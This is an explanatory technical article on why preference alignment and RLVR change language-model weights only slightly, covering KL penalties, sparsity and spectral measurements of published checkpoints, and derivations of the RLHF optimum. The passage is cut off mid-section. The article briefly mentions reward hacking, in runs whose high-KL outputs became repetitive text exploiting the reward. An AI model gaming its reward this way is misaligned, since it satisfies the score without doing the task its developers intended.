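# Why preference alignment changes model weights only slightly: KL constraints, small learning rates and short training runs

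## What does preference alignment train, and what counts as a small change?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers that the network multiplies and adds to compute its output. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion weights, nearly all of them in matrices. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights in stages, each with its own data and objective. Preference alignment, one of the later stages, adjusts them using judgements about which answers are better. Users notice the result at once, but researchers who subtract the old weights from the new ones tend to find a very small difference, and the reason is not obvious.

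### The training pipeline

Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives the right name and then rambles about senators, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

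Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers keep the next-token objective but replace the web text with example answers written by people or stronger models, and the model learns the question-and-answer format. Preference alignment usually starts from the resulting SFT model, so a "small change" below means small relative to the SFT model's weights and doesn't include the change SFT made to the base model.

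The original form of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. A wider gap between two scores should mean that people are more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the SFT model further. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

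The second part of the objective is a penalty, subtracted from the reward, that grows as the new model's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. A coefficient, β, controls how strong the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it was fitted to, and an unrestrained model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The penalty is calculated from the probabilities and has no term for changes in the weights.

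The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, it computes the ratio of the probability under the model in training to the probability under the reference model. The loss falls as this ratio rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly by this measure produce larger gradients than pairs it ranks correctly. The reference model is the baseline for measuring gains, and β sets their scale. Among DPO's variants, KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, and SimPO uses no reference model.

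Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. RLVR doesn't use preference data, but much of the recent evidence on weight changes comes from it.

The stages differ a good deal in size. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 recipe uses roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Even DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

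### What a training step does

All of these stages change the weights in the same way. A loss function scores the model's performance on some examples as one number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would change as that weight increased. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales the step, the batch is the set of examples used to compute one step, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

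Most alignment runs use the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so weights with tiny gradients and those with huge ones move by similar amounts, roughly the learning rate or less per step.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), which compares several preference losses, uses AdamW for one epoch with a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate rises to that peak over the first tenth of the run and then declines. At the same batch size, one epoch on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset popular in open projects, takes about 477 steps to cover its roughly 61,000 training pairs.

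After training, developers usually store the weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. A weight that training moved from 7 to 7.01 is therefore saved as exactly 7.

### Distance between weights and distance between outputs

The starting weights are θ₀, the trained weights are θ₁, and their difference is Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. We can measure how far the model has moved by the size of Δθ, which is a distance in parameter space, or by comparing what the two models would write.

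The standard measure for the second comparison is the KL divergence. For a prompt x and answers y, with π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for those of the reference model, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y sampled from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is 0 for two identical distributions. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says practitioners estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training, scoring the same tokens under both models and taking the difference. He adds that KL is not a true metric. Swapping the two models generally changes the value. The value also depends on the prompts, so a model can be close to its reference on the training prompts and further away on others.

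The same change in weights can produce very different KL divergences. For example, a model with one weight might answer yes or no, with the log-odds of "yes" equal to the weight times the input. If the weight moves from 0 to 0.02, the probability of "yes" for an input of 1 rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats. For an input of 100, the probability rises to 88% and the divergence is 0.33 nats, several thousand times as much.

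For small updates to real networks there is a general relation, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use to analyse RLVR:

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movements of the weights in each direction. The relation comes from calculus and applies equally to preference training. For the same increase in KL, the weights can move much further in directions where F is close to zero than in directions where it is large. Some movements leave KL unchanged. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Base and shuffled the order of its attention heads before training. This changed the weights greatly, but the edited layers computed exactly the same function as before.

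### Measures of weight change

The simplest measure is the relative norm, ‖Δθ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. A value of 0.01 means the difference is 1% as long as the starting weight vector. Cosine similarity compares direction and ignores length. It equals 1 when θ₀ and θ₁ point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers also take the cosine between the Δθ of two training runs to see whether both moved the weights in the same direction.

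Update sparsity is the share of weights that count as unchanged. It describes only the update, so a model can have a very sparse update without a single zero weight. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treat two bf16 values as equal if they differ by at most 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance ignores a weight's size. For example, a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ counts as unchanged, although bf16 stores the two as clearly distinct numbers. Their own test allows a difference of one part in a thousand of the larger value. That is finer than the spacing of bf16, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. Sparsity figures from the two tests are not directly comparable.

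The rank of an update to a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Rank is easy to confuse with sparsity, which is the share of entries left unchanged. Changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and nothing else leaves 99.9% of the entries unchanged, but the update can still have the full rank of 1,000. Adding the same nonzero constant to every entry changes the whole matrix through an update of rank 1.

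A weight matrix stretches its inputs by certain factors along certain perpendicular directions, and those factors are its singular values. Zhu and colleagues measure how much the singular values change by taking the norm of the difference between the old and new lists and dividing it by the norm of the old list. They also use principal angles, which show how far the most strongly stretched directions have rotated. Both measures can be applied to other matrices, such as those of activations, the intermediate values inside the network as it processes text. This gives a third kind of distance, closer to behaviour than weight change is. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies both measures to activations and reports less drift after RLVR than after SFT.

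These measures can give very different results even for a model with four weights. Let θ₀ be (1, 7, 7, 1), read as a two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 7) and (7, 1). Its norm is 10 and its singular values are 8 and 6. Here are three possible results of training.

| Weights after training | Relative norm of Δθ | Cosine with θ₀ | Update sparsity | Rank of Δθ | Change in singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
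| (2, 7, 7, 1) | 0.10 | 0.995 | 75% | 1 | 0.07 |
| (1.01, 6.99, 7.01, 1.01) | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0% | 2 | 0.001 |
| (7, 1, 1, 7) | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Measured by sparsity, the top row is the small change and the middle row is a complete rewrite, but the middle row's relative norm is one-fiftieth of the top row's. Saving the middle row in bf16 raises its sparsity from 0% to 50%, because 6.99 and 7.01 both round to 7, while each 1.01 is stored as roughly 1.008 and still counts as changed. The bottom row has a very large norm but the same singular values as before, because the change only swaps the two rows of the matrix. If the columns of the next matrix in the network are swapped to match, the model's outputs stay the same and the KL divergence is 0.

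### The claim and its candidate causes

One explanation for why preference alignment changes the weights only slightly is regularisation. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), who improve aligned models by moving the weights further along Δθ, wrote that alignment algorithms typically include a regularisation term, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the trained weights close to the starting ones. *NLSR* (2024), on restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, says the same of RLHF, DPO and KTO. Low learning rates and short runs, often a single epoch, may also help explain the small changes. Lambert recalls that the breakthrough DPO models of late 2023 all depended on finding a lower learning rate. Many recipes also clip gradients, which caps the norm of the gradient at each step. Mukherjee and colleagues point to the training data.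 If the answers already have a high probability under the model, as they do with on-policy data (answers sampled from the model in training), the weights may need to change little. Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates away from the matrices' dominant directions, and that bf16 then hides many of the smallest changes.

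## How far do the weights move in published models?

Developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after a training stage, so anyone can subtract one set from the other to see how far the weights moved. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for a range of public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed within 10⁻⁵ of their starting values.

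### Preference-trained models

The table below gives their counts at that tolerance and, where they tried it, at a tolerance a thousand times tighter. The last four rows come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and other checkable tasks, and the other rows come from preference training.

| Trained model | Method | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
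| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Base-SFT | KTO | 81.2% | not given |
| Llama 3 8B Base-SFT | SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B Base-SFT | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
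| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 7.7% | not given |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 2 7B PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not given |

The two Tülu models are the clearest examples of the standard pipeline, which applies DPO to an SFT model. DPO left 80% of the weights unchanged in the 8B model and 95% in the 70B model. Mukherjee and colleagues say that larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, but they base this on few such pairs.

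The tolerance affects the share of weights counted as unchanged much more for some models than for others. At 10⁻⁸, that share falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for the Eurus KTO model, but by only about five points for Tülu 3 8B. The counts barely differ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, so the right-hand column is probably close to an exact comparison of the stored numbers. By that count, excluding Zephyr, preference training changed between 12% and 41% of the weights in models that started from an SFT or instruction-tuned model.

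The gap between the columns also roughly shows how big the changes were. About six in seven of the changed weights in the Eurus KTO model moved by 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with fewer than a quarter in Tülu 3 8B. bf16 can record a change that small only in weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, because neighbouring bf16 numbers are further apart at larger values.

The paper's main table lists SimPO's 86.5% under the Llama 3 Instruct model, but the appendix, which lists four SimPO models separately, shows that figure for the Base-SFT model and 76.4% for the Instruct model. The appendix is more detailed and probably right.

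Two models fall outside the headline range. Mistral ORPO alpha, at 53.2%, is the easier to explain. ORPO trains on example answers and preferences in a single stage, usually from a base model, so the difference includes changes that other recipes make during SFT.

Zephyr 7B beta, an early DPO model from Hugging Face, is a more serious exception because more than 90% of its weights changed. The paper gives the unchanged share as 6.8% in the text and 7.7% in a table. The 7.7% looks right, because 6.8% is the table's figure for the two Llama 3.1 8B rows just above Zephyr's. Those rows are an SFT run and a DPO run, so their identical figures are a little suspicious. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute Zephyr's dense update to training data unlike the model's own answers. However, their table doesn't name the checkpoint they subtracted. Hugging Face put Zephyr through SFT before DPO, so if the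 comparison started from the Mistral base model, much of the change would have come from SFT.

### Supervised fine-tuning and a stricter count

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the SFT versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and Eurus 2 7B with the models each started from and found only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. In the Tülu 3 8B pipeline, SFT therefore changed at least 85% of the weights, while DPO changed fewer than 19%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two stages differ in their data, learning rates and starting points as well as their objectives.

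Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with their stricter, bit-for-bit test. All the reinforcement learning models in this count were trained with RLVR, so it includes no preference-trained models.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
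| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | RLVR | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | RLVR | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code | RLVR | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | RLVR | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | RLVR | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | RLVR | 61.7% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RLVR | 69.5% |
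| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RLVR | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | the paper's own run | RLVR | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RLVR | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RLVR | 91.7% |

The two Qwen3-14B-Base rows are the fairest comparison because both runs started from the same base model and reached similar performance on the mathematics they trained for. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RLVR left 68.3% unchanged.

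The two papers' figures differ partly because of how unchanged weights are counted. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of merging RLVR models, applied the 10⁻⁵ tolerance to two of the same checkpoints. It found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder, each more than 20 points above the strict count. SFT usually changes more weights than reinforcement learning does, but the ranges overlap. In the same study, one SFT model, MiniMath, kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while an RLVR model trained with an algorithm called GPG kept only 46.5%.

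Longer training changes more of the weights. NVIDIA trained the ProRL models with reinforcement learning for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following, and they have the lowest shares of unchanged weights among the RLVR models in the table. Wu and colleagues also tracked a 1B and a 4B model during PPO training and found that the share of unchanged weights fell steadily.

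It is unclear how far the share of unchanged weights would eventually fall. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 saved checkpoints from a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. The unchanged share fell gradually and showed signs of levelling off at around 80%. About 8% of the weights changed during the run but returned to their original values by the end. DeepSeek R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many as PRIME, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged by the looser test. Because it is also far larger than the other models, its result doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

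These figures all describe weights stored in bf16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that the smallest update bf16 can register is roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, while *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to a 32-bit copy can change every weight. A weight listed as unchanged in these tables therefore kept the same stored value, but training may still have produced updates too small for bf16 to register.

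### Where the changes fall

The changes are spread across the layers. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalisation, the small rescaling steps between the matrices, which hardly changed. Wu and colleagues report much the same for RLVR, with few changes to the first and last matrices, which convert tokens to numbers and back. In their SFT models, the last matrix changed considerably.

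The updates also had nearly full rank. Averaged over each model's matrices, the rank was 99.8% of its maximum for Tülu 3 8B after DPO, 99.2% for Llama 3 8B after KTO, and 99.4% and 99.5% for two models trained on mathematics. Training therefore changed the matrices in almost every direction, but many of those changes could be tiny, because any nonzero change counts toward the rank. The gains don't seem to need full rank, at least in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues cite a report from Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA, a method that confines each update to a low rank, matched full training with a rank of one.

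In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, training runs that started from the same model changed many of the same weights. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO twice, varying only the random seed, which sets the order of the data, among other things. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When they instead replaced the Tülu preference data with pairs built from answers to mathematics problems, the new run changed 14.6% of the weights, and 67.1% of those had also changed in the run on Tülu data. They then compared a DPO run with the published PRIME model, which started from the same SFT model but used a different seed, data and algorithm. PRIME had changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

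These overlaps are well above chance, but in the first result a new seed alone replaced about four in ten of the changed weights. The subnetwork that preference training changes therefore depends partly on the run.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern across five RLVR runs from the same 1.5B model. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In the matrices of one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random sets. The shared changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed around them.

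To find the source of the pattern, Zhu and colleagues went back to the experiment in which they rotated attention matrices and shuffled heads without changing what the model computes. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the edited layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. They take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates.

Rounding in bf16 could explain at least part of this result more simply. A small change is more likely to register in bf16 when the weight is small, and the same paper shows that RLVR changes low-magnitude weights more often than chance would predict. Two runs from one starting model share the same small weights, so the weights they change would overlap even if nothing steered the updates. Rotating a matrix changes which of its entries are small, and shuffling the heads moves the small entries to new positions,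 so either edit would break the overlap under this explanation too.

Two training runs can change many of the same weights but push them up and down in unrelated patterns. Wu and colleagues took two pairs of RLVR models, each pair trained from one starting model, and computed the cosine similarity between the two updates layer by layer. It was close to zero nearly everywhere. Neither pair includes preference-trained models, and I know of no reason to assume that those behave in the same way, since their training data may overlap far more.

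### Retraining only the changed weights

If most weights don't change during training, freezing them might work just as well. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO on Tülu 3 8B and with PRIME on a 7B mathematics model. They trained each model in full and noted which weights had changed. Then they repeated the run from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero at every step for the weights that had not changed the first time.

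The restricted models, trained with the other weights frozen, did at least as well as the full ones. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 over five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the full model. The restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8. Training loss was also lower. Differences of this size could easily be noise.

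The paper makes the stronger claim that the restricted run recovers almost the same model. At the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, 94.0% of the weights matched in the DPO pair and 90.5% in the PRIME pair. Most of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights were selected for not having moved in the first run and couldn't move in the second. All the disagreement is among the weights that were free to change. If those made up about 19% of the DPO model, as in the released Tülu checkpoint, roughly a third of them ended at different values. For PRIME the figure would be about 40%.

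Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models match completely at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. We can't interpret this result without knowing how many of the starting model's weights also match the trained model's at that tolerance, which they don't report. If DPO moved hardly any weight by more than 10⁻⁴, the starting model would match almost completely too.

This procedure also needs a finished run to identify the weights. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) chose the weights before training. For each weight they estimated the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when only that weight changes. They then trained only the highest-scoring weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLVR on mathematics, using four seeds per setting. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered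 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

So an ordinary run can change a far larger share of the weights than the gain requires. Zhang and colleagues point out that the useful subset need not be unique, which fits the seed experiment above. The 0.1% figure comes from RLVR on one small model, though, so it would need to be tested on DPO before being applied there.

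### Singular values, norms and cosines

Zhu and colleagues use two spectral measures, the change in singular values and the rotation of the leading directions, which come closer to measuring distance than a count of changed weights does. They examined an SFT-then-RLVR pipeline on Qwen3-8B-Base, a long RLVR run on the distilled 1.5B model, and the matched pair on Qwen3-14B-Base. After RLVR, the singular values were almost identical to the original ones and the leading directions had turned only slightly. SFT changed both more.

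The paper repeats these tests on two models that other researchers had trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, one with DPO and one with SimPO. Again, the singular values barely changed and the leading directions rotated little. The paper plots these results as curves without summary values, and it lists no SFT model trained from the same Llama checkpoint for this test. The results support the claim that DPO and SimPO changed these matrices little, but they don't show how much smaller the changes were than under SFT.

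A small spectral change is also what we should expect from any small update. For a matrix W₀ that training turns into W₁, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues use is

Σᵢ (σᵢ(W₁) − σᵢ(W₀))² ≤ ‖W₁ − W₀‖²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values in order of size. If the weights move a short distance, the singular values can't move further. The reverse doesn't hold, as the row swap in the four-weight example showed, so stable singular values are consistent with a short Δθ but don't prove it.

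Zhu and colleagues also examined which entries change. They approximate each matrix using only its leading directions and call the largest entries of that approximation the principal weights. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance, as did DPO and SimPO. In another RLVR test, on the 1.5B model, they trained only the principal half of the weights and reached an average of 53.8 on four mathematics benchmarks after 320 steps. Training the other half gave 55.4, and training everything gave 57.4. The order was the same after 500 steps. Training only the non-principal weights seems to work better than training only the principal ones, but the model still learns a good deal either way.

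Most direct measurements of Δθ in preference training come from toxicity experiments on small models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares GPT-2 before and after DPO training to reduce toxic text. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version, and the average "norm difference" was below 10⁻⁵. This held even for the vectors that the study had linked to toxic output. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports cosine similarities of 0.99 for the value vectors in the MLP blocks of every model it covers.

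A cosine above 0.99 is a fairly loose bound. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 14% as long as either one. A difference of 1% would give a cosine of about 0.99995. The GPT-2 vectors may well have been that close, but a cosine reported only as "above 0.99" is not enough to show it. The norm figure looks much tighter, but it could be either the length of the difference or the difference between the two lengths. If it is the latter, the vectors could still be far apart, because a vector can rotate a long way without changing length.

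As for why the weights moved so little, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* suggests KL regularisation as the likely reason.

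## Does the KL penalty in RLHF keep the weights in place?

The KL penalty acts on answer probabilities. It could explain why the weights barely change only if it kept the model's outputs close to the reference model's and if similar outputs implied similar weights. At the values of the penalty coefficient β that developers use, the penalty still allows the outputs to change substantially. Similar outputs also guarantee similar weights only under conditions that are hard to check in a large model.

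### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities π over answers y that maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of answers sampled from π. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 models with this objective. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls theirs the first paper to apply RLHF to language models. They subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each sampled answer, which amounts to the same objective on average. Besides keeping the model in the range where the reward model was accurate, the penalty served to keep the answers varied and, in the story-continuation tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

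The best π has an exact formula. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

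J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same argument, and DPO derives its loss from the formula for π*.

Lambert calls the optimum, π*, the reward-tilted reference. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, π* does too, however high the reward. For any two other answers, π* multiplies the reference model's odds of one against the other by exp(reward difference/β). *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, π* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05.

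Actual training may stop well short of π*. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, the score of a sentiment classifier, so they could estimate the best achievable reward at each level of KL. After two million sampled continuations, their 124M-parameter model's reward was still clearly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### How far the optimum lies from the reference

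Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and one scores a point higher than the other. The table shows the optimum for four values of β.

| β | Probability of the better answer | Log-odds of the better answer | KL at the optimum (nats) | Reward gain divided by β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
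| 0.1 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.69 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9999% | 20 | 0.69 | 10.0 |

At β = 1, the better answer becomes moderately more likely and the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1, the model gives the better answer almost every time and the divergence is 0.69 nats. Lowering β further has almost no effect on the divergence, because a model that always gives the better answer diverges by only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from one that chooses between the two answers with equal probability.

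The last column is an upper limit on KL that applies to any prompt and any reward. The reference model has a KL divergence of 0 from itself, so J(π_ref) is simply its average reward. The optimum must do at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r].

Rearranging gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π*[r] − E_ref[r]) / β.

The KL divergence is therefore at most the reward gain divided by β. This bound also holds for a model that hasn't reached the optimum, as long as J is no lower than it was at the start of training.

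This limit is fairly informative when β is large. It is about twice the true value at β = 1, but more than 14 times the true value at β = 0.05. In this example, KL stays low at small β mainly because the reference model already gives the better answer half the time, not because of the penalty.

As β approaches 0, KL at the optimum rises towards −log p, where p is the probability that the reference model already gives one of the top-scoring answers. If the reference model solves a math problem once in a thousand attempts, this upper limit is about 6.9 nats. The limit is much less useful with a learned reward model, whose highest-scoring output might be nonsense that the reference model would almost never write. In that case −log p could be very large, and only the KL penalty in the objective discourages the model from moving towards such text.

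The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's answers, so we can interpret their coefficients. For Reddit summaries of at most 75 tokens, they used β = 0.03, which allows up to 33 nats of KL for each standard deviation of reward gained. *REBEL* (2024) lists a coefficient of 0.05 for PPO and two other reinforcement learning methods on the same kind of task, which allows up to 20 nats per point of reward. Limits this high can't establish that the outputs stay close to the reference model's.

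### KL values in training runs

A given β doesn't even lead to a predictable KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

e_t = (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

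β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

β rises when KL is above the target, which strengthens the penalty, and falls when KL is below it. Because of the limit on e_t, β can change by at most 2% per update, so it needs about 35 updates to double.

The KL targets were 10 nats for continuing stories in a positive tone and 6 nats for continuing them in a vividly descriptive one, both with a 774M-parameter GPT-2 model. The sentiment-classifier runs with the smaller model had a target of 8 nats. These are substantial distances for continuations of only 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, or about 1.5 times as likely per token. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for descriptiveness.

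When a model is closer to the reference than the target distance, this kind of controller weakens the penalty and lets the model move further away, so the controller also doesn't minimize the distance.

Later experiments show that the penalty restrains the outputs, though not always smoothly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without adaptive control, and found that PPO reached a higher reward but a much higher KL without it. When adaptive control was used, the reward began to fall partway through the run, because the model had already moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, but still had to discard any run that finished with a KL above 20 nats, because higher values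 tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Adaptive control has since become less common. According to Lambert, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library TRL dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and the Allen Institute's open-instruct code now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

### From outputs to weights

For a small weight change Δθ, the KL divergence from the reference model is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where the Fisher matrix F gives the curvature in each direction. The divergence is 0 at the reference model and can't be negative, so its slope there is also 0 and the leading term is quadratic.

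At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the penalty is 0 for every sampled answer and the first update is the same as it would be without a penalty. As the weights move, the pull back towards the reference grows roughly in proportion to β F Δθ, so there is no pull in directions where F is 0.

The KL penalty does little to restrict the weights, as the one-weight model from the first section shows. In that model, the log-odds of "yes" equal the weight times the input. Let "yes" score one point higher than "no" and let the weight start at 0, so that both answers are equally likely. The optimal log-odds are then 1/β, as in the table. If the input is 1, the weight has to move to 1 for β = 1 and to 20 for β = 0.05. If the input is 100, it only has to move to 0.01 and 0.2. For a given β, the KL divergence is the same for both inputs, so the same penalty and the same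 change in behaviour can go with weight changes that differ by a factor of 100.

In the same model, KL can level off while the weight keeps growing. When β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the optimal weight for an input of 1 doubles from 10 to 20, but KL rises by less than 0.001 nats. Once the model is almost certain of its answer, further increases in the weight hardly affect the output, so F is close to 0.

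### The weight bound and its assumptions

Zhu and colleagues use the Fisher relation to derive a limit on how far the weights can move in one update. They developed the argument for RLVR, but the mathematics would apply to a preference reward too.

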